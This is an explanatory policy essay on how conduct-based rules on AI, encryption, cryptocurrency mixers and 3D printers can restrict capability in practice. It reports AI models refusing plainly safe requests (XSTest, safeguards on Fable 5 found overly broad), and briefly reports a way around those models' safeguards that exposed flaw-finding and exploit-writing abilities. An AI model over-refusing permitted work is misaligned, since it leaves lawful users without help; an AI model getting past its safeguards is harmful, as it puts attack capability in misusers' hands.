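# When Does Conduct-Based Regulation of AI Become Capability Restriction in Practice?

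## What separates a rule on conduct from a limit on capability?

Governments that want to limit the harm people do with artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate what people do or the technology itself. Conduct-based regulation takes effect when someone does a particular thing with AI, or when harm results. A law against fraud, for example, applies whether the fraudster writes the letters by hand or has a chatbot write them. Model-based regulation takes effect when an AI model has certain properties, such as a very large amount of computing power used in its training or a high score on a test of hacking skill. Many investors, engineers and policy analysts support conduct-based regulation, mostly because it seems to let developers build what they like and leave the courts to deal with anyone who misuses it.

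Whether a rule on conduct leaves the technology alone depends on how companies respond. A company that faces a penalty when customers misuse its product can try to catch the misusers, but it can also delete the feature they misuse, turn away whole groups of customers, or never launch the product. Where deleting the feature costs less than catching the misusers, a rule that mentions only misuse becomes a capability restriction in practice, meaning it limits what a tool can do or who may have it or build it.

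### From developer to user

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer puts the model in a product, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. A host distributes models or the products that run on them, and a user types in requests. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

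In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) counted seven stages in the full chain: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, the platforms that support them, and end users. Their rule of thumb is that interventions further up the chain are blunter. This is because a user knows what the generated text is for and a deployer knows roughly what its product does, but a chip maker knows neither. A company that cannot tell which customers will misuse its product has few ways to stop them except by refusing everyone.

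This problem is severe for developers of general-purpose models, who choose almost none of the uses people find for them. A firm that builds loan-scoring software, by contrast, knows what the software is for, and lawmakers can hold the firm to standards for lending. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), the supply chain, training process and outputs of generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) do not fit the assumptions behind existing regulation.

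How much a developer can do about misuse depends mainly on whether it keeps the model's weights on its own servers. If it does, it can read requests, refuse some, close accounts and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run them on their own machine and alter them, including by training away the safeguards. The developer cannot monitor that use or take the model back. A duty to monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous product is therefore a burden for the developer of a hosted model but impossible for the developer of an open-weight model to meet, even if the people who drafted it never considered open weights.

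### Ball's three kinds of rule

In May 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball sorted rules on AI into three kinds in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Under model-level regulation, officials oversee and approve the most advanced models. Under use-level regulation, lawmakers write rules for each use they can foresee, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Ball placed the European Union's approach in this category. Under conduct-level regulation, which he favoured, lawmakers rely on general laws that already forbid bad behaviour, and amend them when AI makes a new crime possible. In his words, "murder is murder, theft is theft, and fraud is fraud", whatever tool the criminal uses.

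Ball's example was GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera. During the launch, an OpenAI researcher turned on the camera and asked the model to guess his emotional state, and it did. The EU had just passed the AI Act, which prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had therefore become unlawful in European schools and offices. A manager can lawfully read an employee's face, and Ball saw no obvious reason why software should not be allowed to do the same.

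The comparison leaves out scale. Software can study every face in a call centre all day, which no manager can do, and that is one reason a legislator might treat the two differently. Ball also made the ban sound wider than it is. He first wrote that its application depends on location and context, but ended by calling the ability illegal under the European regime. The Act's ban is limited to workplaces and schools, and it covers putting a system into service only when this is done for the specific purpose of inferring emotions there. The most natural reading is that a general assistant stays lawful until an employer or a school uses it for that purpose.

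Even on that narrow reading, OpenAI has a difficulty that the employer does not. An employer knows whether it is using software to monitor its staff, but OpenAI cannot easily tell from a face and a question whether the user is at work or at home. It can rely on its terms of use, try to detect the setting, or switch the function off for everyone in Europe. If its lawyers chose to switch it off, people would lose a function that the Act allows them to use at home.

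Ball's use-level and conduct-level rules both count as conduct-based regulation, since both depend on what somebody does. But lawmakers have to predict more when they write a use-level rule than when they write a conduct-level rule such as a law against fraud. A use-level rule must name the technology and the setting in advance, and a general-purpose model can be used in more settings than anyone could list.

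### The case for regulating conduct

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a submission against a California bill on large models. Nobody who writes a browser can guarantee that no one will ever do harm with it. Howard argued that if the law makes the creators of such tools liable anyway, in practice only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create them. He wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications instead, in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

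Perault (2025) argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how engineers make it. He wrote the piece for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves hammer-making alone. Congress helped the internet grow in the 1990s without putting obligations on TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data; the law applied to browsers, websites and the people behind them. Perault added that laws against fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations contain no exception for AI. On this view, prosecutors may lack technical training and coordination between agencies, but governments can supply both without a new law on models.

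Another argument is that a supplier cannot always know what a user intends. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has banned fake product reviews, many of which people now write with AI. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, approves of the commission not pursuing the makers of the models. A real customer who wants help with an honest review and a spammer who wants a fake one can type the same words, so no developer could train a model to help one and refuse the other.

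Perault's history is selective, because governments do regulate some products directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that American drug rules apply to each individual drug. The internet analogy also fits some AI companies better than others. Published weights somewhat resemble a protocol, but ChatGPT looks like a website, which Perault would let the law regulate. OpenAI can hardly change what ChatGPT does without changing the model or adding filters.

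Howard expects liability for a customer's misuse to drive small developers out. This is awkward for his own side, because such liability depends on conduct and harm rather than a model's size or abilities, so it sits closest to conduct-level regulation in Ball's scheme. Ball sorted rules by what triggers them, but a rule's effect on models depends at least as much on who is liable for the harm. A fraud law gives a developer no reason to change its model if only the fraudster is liable, but a strong reason if the developer is liable too.

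### The objection that use rules reach further

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a free-market argument against the preference for use rules. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, he wrote that regulating only by "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to business but often covers far more activity than a rule about the technology would, citing the AI Act as an example. As a temporary measure, he preferred to require safety tests and disclosures from the leading laboratories, identified by the computing power they use for training. He thought such tests would not be a meaningful barrier to entry for a training run that costs $100 million or more.

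Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* that officials who regulate use have to check what everyone does with everything. He says this leads to many small interventions, paperwork for everyone and, as the natural end point, universal surveillance. In his view, a rule on the technology applies to the laboratory, and after that "you are free". On testing, he says a developer should worry less about the price of the test than about failing it, and that if it fails, people should ask why.

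Texas nearly tested this objection with HB 1709, a bill its legislature considered until March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan analyzed the text. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. Its definition of a decision included the small steps leading up to the final one, so an employer might have had to write both documents for advertising a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post, or for drafting the advertisement with a chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that such laws could reach millions of harmless uses, and that five to ten American firms develop frontier models.

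They also expected the burden to reach developers. Companies that must write an impact assessment each time they use AI will use less of it, and developers will have fewer customers. This effect is slower than that of a ban, and its size is hard to estimate in advance, but a rule addressed to employers can still shrink the market for models.

Ball answered that Hammond and Mowshowitz had argued against use-level rules and overlooked conduct-level ones. Replying under Ball's essay on Hyperdimensional, Hammond agreed that conduct rules would be better than the European approach, but said they are still broader in scope than a compute threshold, and irrelevant if the aim is to choose which laboratories to watch. He added that he opposed a formal approval process and wanted only oversight under defence and national security powers. Ball replied that approval above a threshold could grow into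 a central planning agency, and that he expected model-level regulation to turn into use-level regulation over time. He did not explain there how this would happen, but one possible reason is that an official who must decide whether a general-purpose model is safe has to ask what people will do with it.

The two men mostly agreed on use rules, and the evidence from Texas supports them. Their remaining dispute confuses how many people a rule covers with how much it can stop each of them from doing. Hammond is right that a fraud statute covers everybody and a compute threshold covers a handful of firms. But a fraud statute prohibits only fraud, while an approval process can keep a finished model off the market before anyone has misused it.

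Compute thresholds can miss capable models, though Mowshowitz thought they err only by catching developers who spend a lot and get a poor model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations. Difficulties like this led them to propose regulating large developers as firms.

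Technology-neutral laws are also less neutral than Ball's position requires. Hammond also argues that legislators wrote existing laws expecting officials to enforce them imperfectly. If AI makes violations easy to detect, every old law becomes stricter without a vote. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. A fraud or defamation statute that has never caused problems for a software company could start to do so simply because violations became easier to find.

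### Four signs of a restriction in practice

Arguments about whether a rule "really" targets models go nowhere unless the two sides can agree on something to look for. Four changes are visible from outside a company, and each of them limits what a tool can do or who has it:

1. A developer does not release a model, or withdraws it, in one country or everywhere.
2. A developer that would have published a model's weights offers the model only as a hosted service.
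3. A developer or deployer removes a function for everybody, lawful users included.
4. Some builders drop out, for instance when a startup closes its AI product or a volunteer project takes its model down.

A limit on capability affects lawful users too. If a chatbot recognises a fraudster and refuses to help, the fraud law has worked and nobody else has lost anything, but if it stops helping anyone write product reviews, honest customers have lost a tool. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that burdensome mandates or unclear liability could make models so cautious that they refuse complex or sensitive topics and become worse tutors and research assistants. They cite the XSTest benchmark, which showed that language models sometimes refuse plainly safe requests because the wording touches on something sensitive.

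XSTest also shows that these signs need careful handling, because models already refuse too much for reasons that have little to do with any statute. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found the safeguards on its model Fable 5 overly broad. Anthropic itself chose those safeguards to keep people from using the model for hacking. Developers likewise keep weights private because selling access is their business, and startups close for many reasons. Showing that a rule caused a restriction requires comparing the same company before and after the rule, comparing its product in countries with and without the rule, or at least finding a reason the company gave at the time. The hosted-only case is the hardest, since it requires knowing what a developer would otherwise have published.

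None of the four settles whether a rule is bad, either. Someone who believes that publishing the weights of a strong hacking model would lead to disaster will see a hosted-only release as a sign that the law is working.

### A direct restriction: the export-control order of June 2026

A government can also restrict capability openly, as the United States did on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees inside the United States, access to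 either model.

According to public accounts, another American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but outsiders had little other evidence because the department did not publish the order.

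The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

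This was clearly a limit on capability, because the letter named two models, was based on what they could do, and did not depend on any user having done harm. "Is-informed" letters are fairly common for shipments of chips to China, but the breadth of this one had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers added that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

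Part of the effect was nevertheless indirect. The letter concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost the models because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were American. A developer that cannot tell honest users from fraudsters faces the same choice between cutting off everyone and risking a violation, even under a law that never mentions models. Anthropic could obey within hours because the weights were on servers it controlled. If it had published them, it could not have cut off access.

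Unlike most de facto restrictions, this one was a written order that could be challenged in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. When a developer drops a function because its lawyers are worried about liability, customers who miss the function have no government order to challenge.

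## What happened when rules against crime reached encryption?

With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys that unscramble a message or file. The company that carries or stores the data cannot read it, so it cannot give the contents to the police even when a judge orders it to.

Banks and terrorists can use the same encryption, and a provider that cannot read the traffic cannot tell them apart. Since the 1990s, governments have sometimes limited the strength of the encryption that companies may sell, and at other times left encryption lawful and acted against the crimes it hides. When they acted against the crimes, the effect on encryption depended largely on whether a company that could not read its customers' data could still comply.

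### Export-grade encryption

American export controls in the 1990s restricted encryption itself. Until 1996 the government classified encryption products as munitions and capped the key length in exported products. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that many companies responded by exporting a weaker version or staying out of foreign markets. They wrote it for the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for strong encryption, but the weaker versions are documented.

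Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10^26 times as many. Netscape, the browser company, made a US edition with 128-bit keys and an International edition with 40-bit keys. Engineers called the 40-bit kind "export-grade".

The Clinton administration maintained that 40-bit encryption was adequate for commercial use. In August 1995 two programmers in Sweden and Britain, and another working independently in France, broke Netscape's version by running clusters of workstations for eight days, according to course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Five months later Andrew Twyman broke it at MIT with a single graphics workstation.

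The commercial damage is harder to establish. Kehl and colleagues report that experts in the mid-1990s projected billions of dollars in losses. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued over the controls, concludes on his cr.yp.to blog (2024) that they limited the security of internet commerce but not its growth. He points out that Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999 with the controls still in place. Shops that used encryption mostly used weak keys. One company's sales are not enough to show that the controls did not slow growth, but shoppers rarely know how strong their encryption is, so weak encryption plausibly did not put them off.

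In the early 1990s, Bernstein was a graduate student who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program along with a paper explaining it. The rules required him to get a licence first. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judge Fletcher wrote that they operated as a "prepublication licensing scheme". The judges also stressed that not all software is expression, as Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression notes in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

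The ruling lasted less than five months, though people still cite it as proof that code is speech. On 30 September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the lower court dismissed his case in 2003. Whether code is speech came up again in disputes over files for 3D-printed guns.

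The relaxation had begun in 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. For a time, officials offered to let companies export encryption with longer keys if they kept copies of the keys that investigators could obtain. The government had tried a similar approach at home in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government held copies of. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in May 1994, and the project failed. Companies and privacy groups fought the export version too. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove almost all limits on retail products, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. It is hard to say how much Bernstein's lawsuit contributed, since industry was pressing for the same change.

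Many programs went on supporting export-grade encryption long after anyone needed it. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a type of encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker positioned between the two could tamper with this negotiation to make them use export-grade keys, which the attacker could then break. The FREAK attack, announced in March, exploited 512-bit RSA keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described the Logjam attack, which exploited weak versions of Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret. The strength of Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime number, and most of the servers that still accepted the export-grade version used the same one. The researchers did the slow part of the calculation once for that prime and could then break individual connections quickly.

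About 8% of the million most popular websites and all modern browsers were initially vulnerable to Logjam. Bhargavan warned other researchers in slides that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later". The controls had applied only to exports, but the attacks also worked on Americans.

### The wiretap law and the liability bills

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone carriers to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. This duty could have ended end-to-end encryption on the telephone network, but Congress exempted carriers from decrypting what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The Act also stops officials from requiring any specific design of equipment.

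Under this exemption, a company has to help only if it holds the keys, so a provider that would rather stay out of investigations has a reason to adopt end-to-end encryption. The Act also leaves out messaging apps, although regulators extended it to broadband and some internet telephone services in 2005.

Carriers that did build access for the police created a target for hackers. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telecommunications companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

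The EARN IT bills would have put pressure on encryption by increasing platforms' legal liability. Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first one in March 2020 to reduce the spread of child sexual abuse images. American law protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The original bill would have made platforms earn that protection in cases about abuse images by following practices that a government commission recommended. The Senate Judiciary Committee made the practices voluntary but removed the protection in such cases altogether, which would have exposed platforms to civil suits and state prosecutions. Senators introduced similar bills in 2022 and 2023. The committee approved both, but neither became law.

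Critics, including Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford, argued that this amounted to a ban on end-to-end encryption. Platforms find most known abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of images that investigators have already identified, which they cannot do on their servers if they cannot see the uploads. A victim could sue, arguing that the platform had recklessly chosen a design that kept it from noticing the images. Even if the platform expected to win, it would face suits in many states under different standards of fault, and it could avoid most of them by dropping encryption. It could also scan pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, but the critics considered that another way of breaking encryption.

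Blumenthal replied in 2020 that the bill did not deal with encryption at all. The sponsors argued more broadly that other businesses can be sued by the people they harm, and that platforms had used their exemption to neglect abused children. The 2022 bill provided that using encryption could not by itself make a platform liable, though a court could still consider it as evidence. Blumenthal defended allowing it as evidence, saying that a blanket exemption would give companies an easy way to escape responsibility.

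He had a point, since a platform that knows its service is full of abuse images should not be able to defend itself merely by mentioning encryption. But most plaintiffs would also cite ignored complaints or a shortage of moderators, and the platform's lawyers would have to advise on how a jury would see all the evidence together. The critics were probably right that the bills would have made encryption more expensive to offer. It is unknown whether the extra cost would have made a large platform abandon it, because no platform ever had to decide.

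### Prosecuting the developers of Tornado Cash

Prosecutors in the Netherlands and the United States have charged individual developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Most cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, so anyone can trace money between accounts. A mixer obscures the trail by pooling many people's deposits and letting each depositor withdraw to a new account. Tornado Cash does this with smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the cryptocurrency's network. People use it for privacy, and hackers use it to hide stolen money.

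In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. At least $1.2 billion from at least 36 thefts passed through the mixer, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). Pertsev had argued that users were responsible for abuse and that the mixer's technical design made it impossible for him to stop them. The judges answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have designed the mixer to allow it.

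Money laundering is a crime of conduct, and no Dutch law forbids writing a mixer. Yet on the court's reasoning, a developer who publishes a tool he cannot police, knowing that criminals use it, takes on responsibility for their crimes. He could avoid this by adding controls, which would mean building a different tool, or by not publishing. Developers of open-weight AI models are in a similar position, because they cannot monitor or recall their models either. But the parallel is limited, because the judges also found that Tornado Cash itself did the concealing, that it suited criminal use, and that Pertsev kept improving it after he knew about the stolen money. A general-purpose model has far more lawful uses, and its developer usually knows much less about any particular crime.

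Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compared the verdict to blaming a car manufacturer for a getaway car. She also stressed that nobody can change the contracts, and asked whether a developer should be responsible forever for what others do with them. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, reported her panel remarks in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026). The car comparison has a weakness, because a manufacturer does not usually keep improving a model for customers it knows are bank robbers. Her point about unchangeable code is stronger. People were still using the contracts after Pertsev went to prison, so the prosecution did not take the mixer away from criminals. If it restricted anything, it restricted the tools that other developers are willing to write. A lawyer for a cryptocurrency company on the same panel predicted that founders would avoid the EU, but he named none who had.

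In the American case, a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2025 on a narrower charge of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that he had knowingly moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, and that the founders had made over $12 million. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors were free to try him on them again. The charge he was convicted of carries up to five years in prison. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises other developers to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without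 ill intent was not a crime. The Dutch authorities released Pertsev in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 he still had no hearing date, and his supporters hoped for one in 2027.

The US Treasury had also tried to restrict the mixer directly by sanctioning Tornado Cash in August 2022. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer, and the software host GitHub took the code down for a time. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because code that nobody owns or controls is not property it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

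### Apple and the British notice

Since 2016, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act has let the British government order a technology company to keep or develop the technical means of helping investigators. Before issuing this order, called a technical capability notice, a minister must consider the cost, whether the change is feasible and how many users it affects, and a senior judge must approve it (MacAnorak, 2026, *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*). Even with a notice in place, police and intelligence agencies still need a warrant or similar authorisation to read a particular person's data. The company generally may not reveal that it has received a notice.

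In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that British officials had secretly served such a notice on Apple the month before. They reportedly wanted a way into encrypted data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for users anywhere in the world. The obstacle was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting introduced in late 2022 that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple still encrypts the data but holds most of the keys itself and can decrypt files when it receives a lawful demand. Even with the setting on, Apple holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars.

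On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the United Kingdom. It has never publicly said why, and could not while the secrecy rule applied. The security expert Schneier (2026) says in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that the notice was the reason. Martin (2026) writes more cautiously in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the setting.

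The other choices were worse for Apple. It could have kept the setting unchanged and disobeyed, but the government can enforce a notice in court. It could have stopped selling iCloud in Britain and lost a large market. Or it could have kept the setting and stored a spare copy of each user's key. It would then have had to design a store of keys, guard it against hackers and foreign governments, and break its promise never to build a master key. British users would have gained almost nothing from the altered setting, because Apple already holds the keys under standard protection. Withdrawing the setting required no new system. New users stayed on the standard service, for which Apple had been answering warrants for years.

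In that respect the British notice differed sharply from CALEA. A carrier could comply with CALEA by not having the keys, but not having them was what put Apple in conflict with the reported notice. The notice was also closer to a direct order about design than a fraud law or a liability bill would be, though as far as is publicly known it did not require Apple to withdraw anything.

If the first notice really covered users worldwide, withdrawing the feature only in Britain did not fully satisfy it, because Apple still could not open protected accounts elsewhere. AppleInsider's *Apple turns off data protection in the UK* described the move as technical compliance, which would be true only if the notice was limited to Britain.

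According to Apple, new users in Britain can no longer get end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos, notes and files in iCloud Drive. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health records, remain end-to-end encrypted by default, as do iMessage and FaceTime. The loss of end-to-end encryption for backups can also expose messages, because a standard iCloud backup can include the key to a user's stored messages. Some press reports overstated the loss. The Law Society of Ireland, in *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain*, reported that customers' iCloud data would not be encrypted, but Apple still encrypts it and holds the keys.

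People who had already turned the setting on kept it. Apple cannot switch it off remotely, and said it would give these users time to turn it off themselves or lose their iCloud accounts. It had set no deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Two people in Britain with the same phone can therefore have different protection, depending on whether they turned the setting on before February 2025.

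Apple still offered the feature everywhere else. British users who wanted similar protection could make an encrypted backup on their own computer, encrypt files before uploading them, or use another company's end-to-end encrypted storage. A careful criminal could do the same. The people most likely to have lost protection were those who would have turned on a phone setting but would not look for a substitute. In a 2018 essay, however, technical staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that investigators had access.

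The government's case rests on a comparison with older kinds of search. A judge can authorise the police to enter a suspect's home, open a parcel or search a car, and a spokesperson told Martin that "The online world is no different." By the government's account, Apple had been helping to catch criminals for several years, and the notice required only that it remain able to do so. The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies", should make decisions about public safety. The argument is serious because Advanced Data Protection was barely two years old when the government acted, and before it existed investigators with a warrant could obtain most iCloud backups. A minister could reasonably ask why one company's product update should end that access.

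The comparison with a house search omits the risk to other people. Searching one house does not weaken the neighbours' locks, but when Apple holds the keys to millions of accounts, someone who breaks into its systems or deceives its staff can reach people whose cases no judge has considered. Apple cited the rise in data breaches as a reason for its disappointment, and the theft of police wiretap data from American carriers shows that the danger is real. But Apple has run iCloud this way for most users for years, so it can hardly call the standard service reckless. The dispute is over whether lawful users may choose stronger protection.

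Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the judges refused in April 2025. American politicians also objected to the notice. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. *Britain didn't drop its Apple backdoor* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as aimed only at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

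The narrower order protected foreign users but did not restore the feature in Britain. If anything, it made the withdrawal match the order more closely, because Apple could now comply by denying the setting to the users the order covered, except those who had already turned it on.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would damage national security. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard Apple's case together with one from Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. Newspapers had cited government sources when reporting the notice, and the judges inferred that officials had authorised those briefings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges thought "anyone with even a passing interest"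 already knew about the notice. The government had refused for 21 months to confirm or deny the order, which appears to have caused millions of people to lose a security feature.

The judges kept the notice's contents secret and did not decide whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. It also questions whether the Act allows ministers to regulate the security features a company offers its customers. If the tribunal agrees on the second point, the government would have to ask Parliament for that power openly.

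## What happened when rules against illegal guns reached 3D printers?

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of plastic or another material. It works from a digital model, often an STL file, which describes the object's surface. A program called a slicer divides the model into horizontal layers and converts them into G-code, a list of movements for the machine. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out the movements. The same machine can make a toy, part of a prosthetic limb or the frame of a pistol, and the company that sold it usually doesn't know what a customer is printing.

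Between 2022 and 2025 California passed three laws against people who make untraceable guns or help others make them. A company selling ordinary printers could obey all three without changing its product. In 2026 California and New York passed laws about what the printer itself can do.

### California's rules for people, 2022 to 2025

Federal law requires gun manufacturers to put a serial number on every gun so that police can trace it. A ghost gun has no serial number, usually because someone assembled it from a kit of parts, milled it or printed it. California's AB 1621, passed in 2022, restricted making, selling and possessing ghost guns and the unfinished parts used to make them. By 2023, only a state-licensed manufacturer could lawfully print a gun in California, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023).

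These rules placed the duty on the person who made, sold or held the gun. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a later bill, includes no knowledge requirement in its summary of the printing ban, though someone who prints a gun almost certainly knows they are doing so.

AB 1089 extended the rules to suppliers by allowing lawsuits against anyone who knowingly gives gun-making files to a person in California, with exceptions for licensed manufacturers, the military, police and forensic laboratories. It also prohibited selling or advertising a printer in a way that knowingly or recklessly helps someone make guns illegally. Courts presume that a seller has broken this rule if it marketed to people who want to make guns and did not check the buyer's legal status, but the seller can rebut the presumption. State law also bans printers whose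 sole or primary function is making guns. This ban restricts a tool, but narrowly, because ordinary printers have many other uses.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1263* (2025) extended liability further by making it unlawful to cause, aid, promote or facilitate the illegal manufacture of guns. Someone who does so knowingly or wilfully commits a misdemeanour, and the authorities or an injured person can also sue someone who was only reckless. "Facilitate" could cover any printer sale, since every sale makes printing a gun a little easier, but recklessness normally means ignoring a serious known risk. A company that sold to the general public had to be careful about its advertising and about buyers who announced plans to make guns illegally, but it did not have to inspect anyone's prints. The three laws gave it no strong reason to build a less capable printer.

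### Why legislators turned to the machine

Police can enforce a law against making guns only when they find the gun or its maker, and printing happens in private. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, argued that earlier laws had relied on prohibition and deterrence, and that a rule on printers could prevent guns from being made. It described a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. It also described a man on probation for domestic violence whose printer was still running in a closet when officers arrived and found 35 devices for turning pistols into machine guns.

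The statistics are weaker evidence than these cases. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. The Justice Department report behind these figures does not give the number of guns that came from printers, and some were made from kits. The total can also rise because police submit more of the guns they find.

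Everytown reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns alone rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, an elevenfold increase. The legislature's analyses quote the percentage without the number of guns, so a reader cannot tell whether it means dozens or thousands. Some individual cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. The bill's author cited a raid in Santa Rosa where police seized three printers and 167 guns, but 150 of those guns had originally carried serial numbers, which someone had obliterated, so most of the guns probably came from factories.

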